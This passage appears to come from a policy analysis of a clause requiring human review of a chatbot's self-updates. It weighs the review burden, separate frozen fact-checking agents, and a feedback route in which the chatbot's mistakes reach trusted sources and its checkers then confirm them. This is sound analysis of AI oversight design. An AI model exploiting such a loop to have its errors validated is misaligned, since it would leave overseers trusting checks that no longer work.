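If the agents run on the model that the loop is updating, each update can change what they accept as true, so Paragraph 4 requires a person to review every update. With 10,000 sessions a day and 20 claims in each, reviewers would have to read 200,000 claims a day, which would take nearly 6,700 hours at two minutes a claim. In practice, the clause would forbid this version of the chatbot.

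The developer could comply by running the agents on a separate model that stays the same until a person approves a replacement. The chatbot's updates could then no longer alter its fact-checkers directly, but they might still affect them indirectly, because people publish what chatbots tell them. If the chatbot's mistakes reached the trusted sources, the agents would find them there and report that the chatbot had been right.

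It is unclear whether paragraph 4 covers this. On a broad reading, an update "could change" the standard for a correct answer whenever the chatbot's words might end up in a source, which is true of almost any popular chatbot. On a narrow reading, the clause doesn't cover feedback that passes through the rest of the internet. The developer could avoid the problem by limiting the agents to an archive that closed before the chatbot's release, but then the chatbot couldn't learn about later events, which is one of the main reasons to update it.
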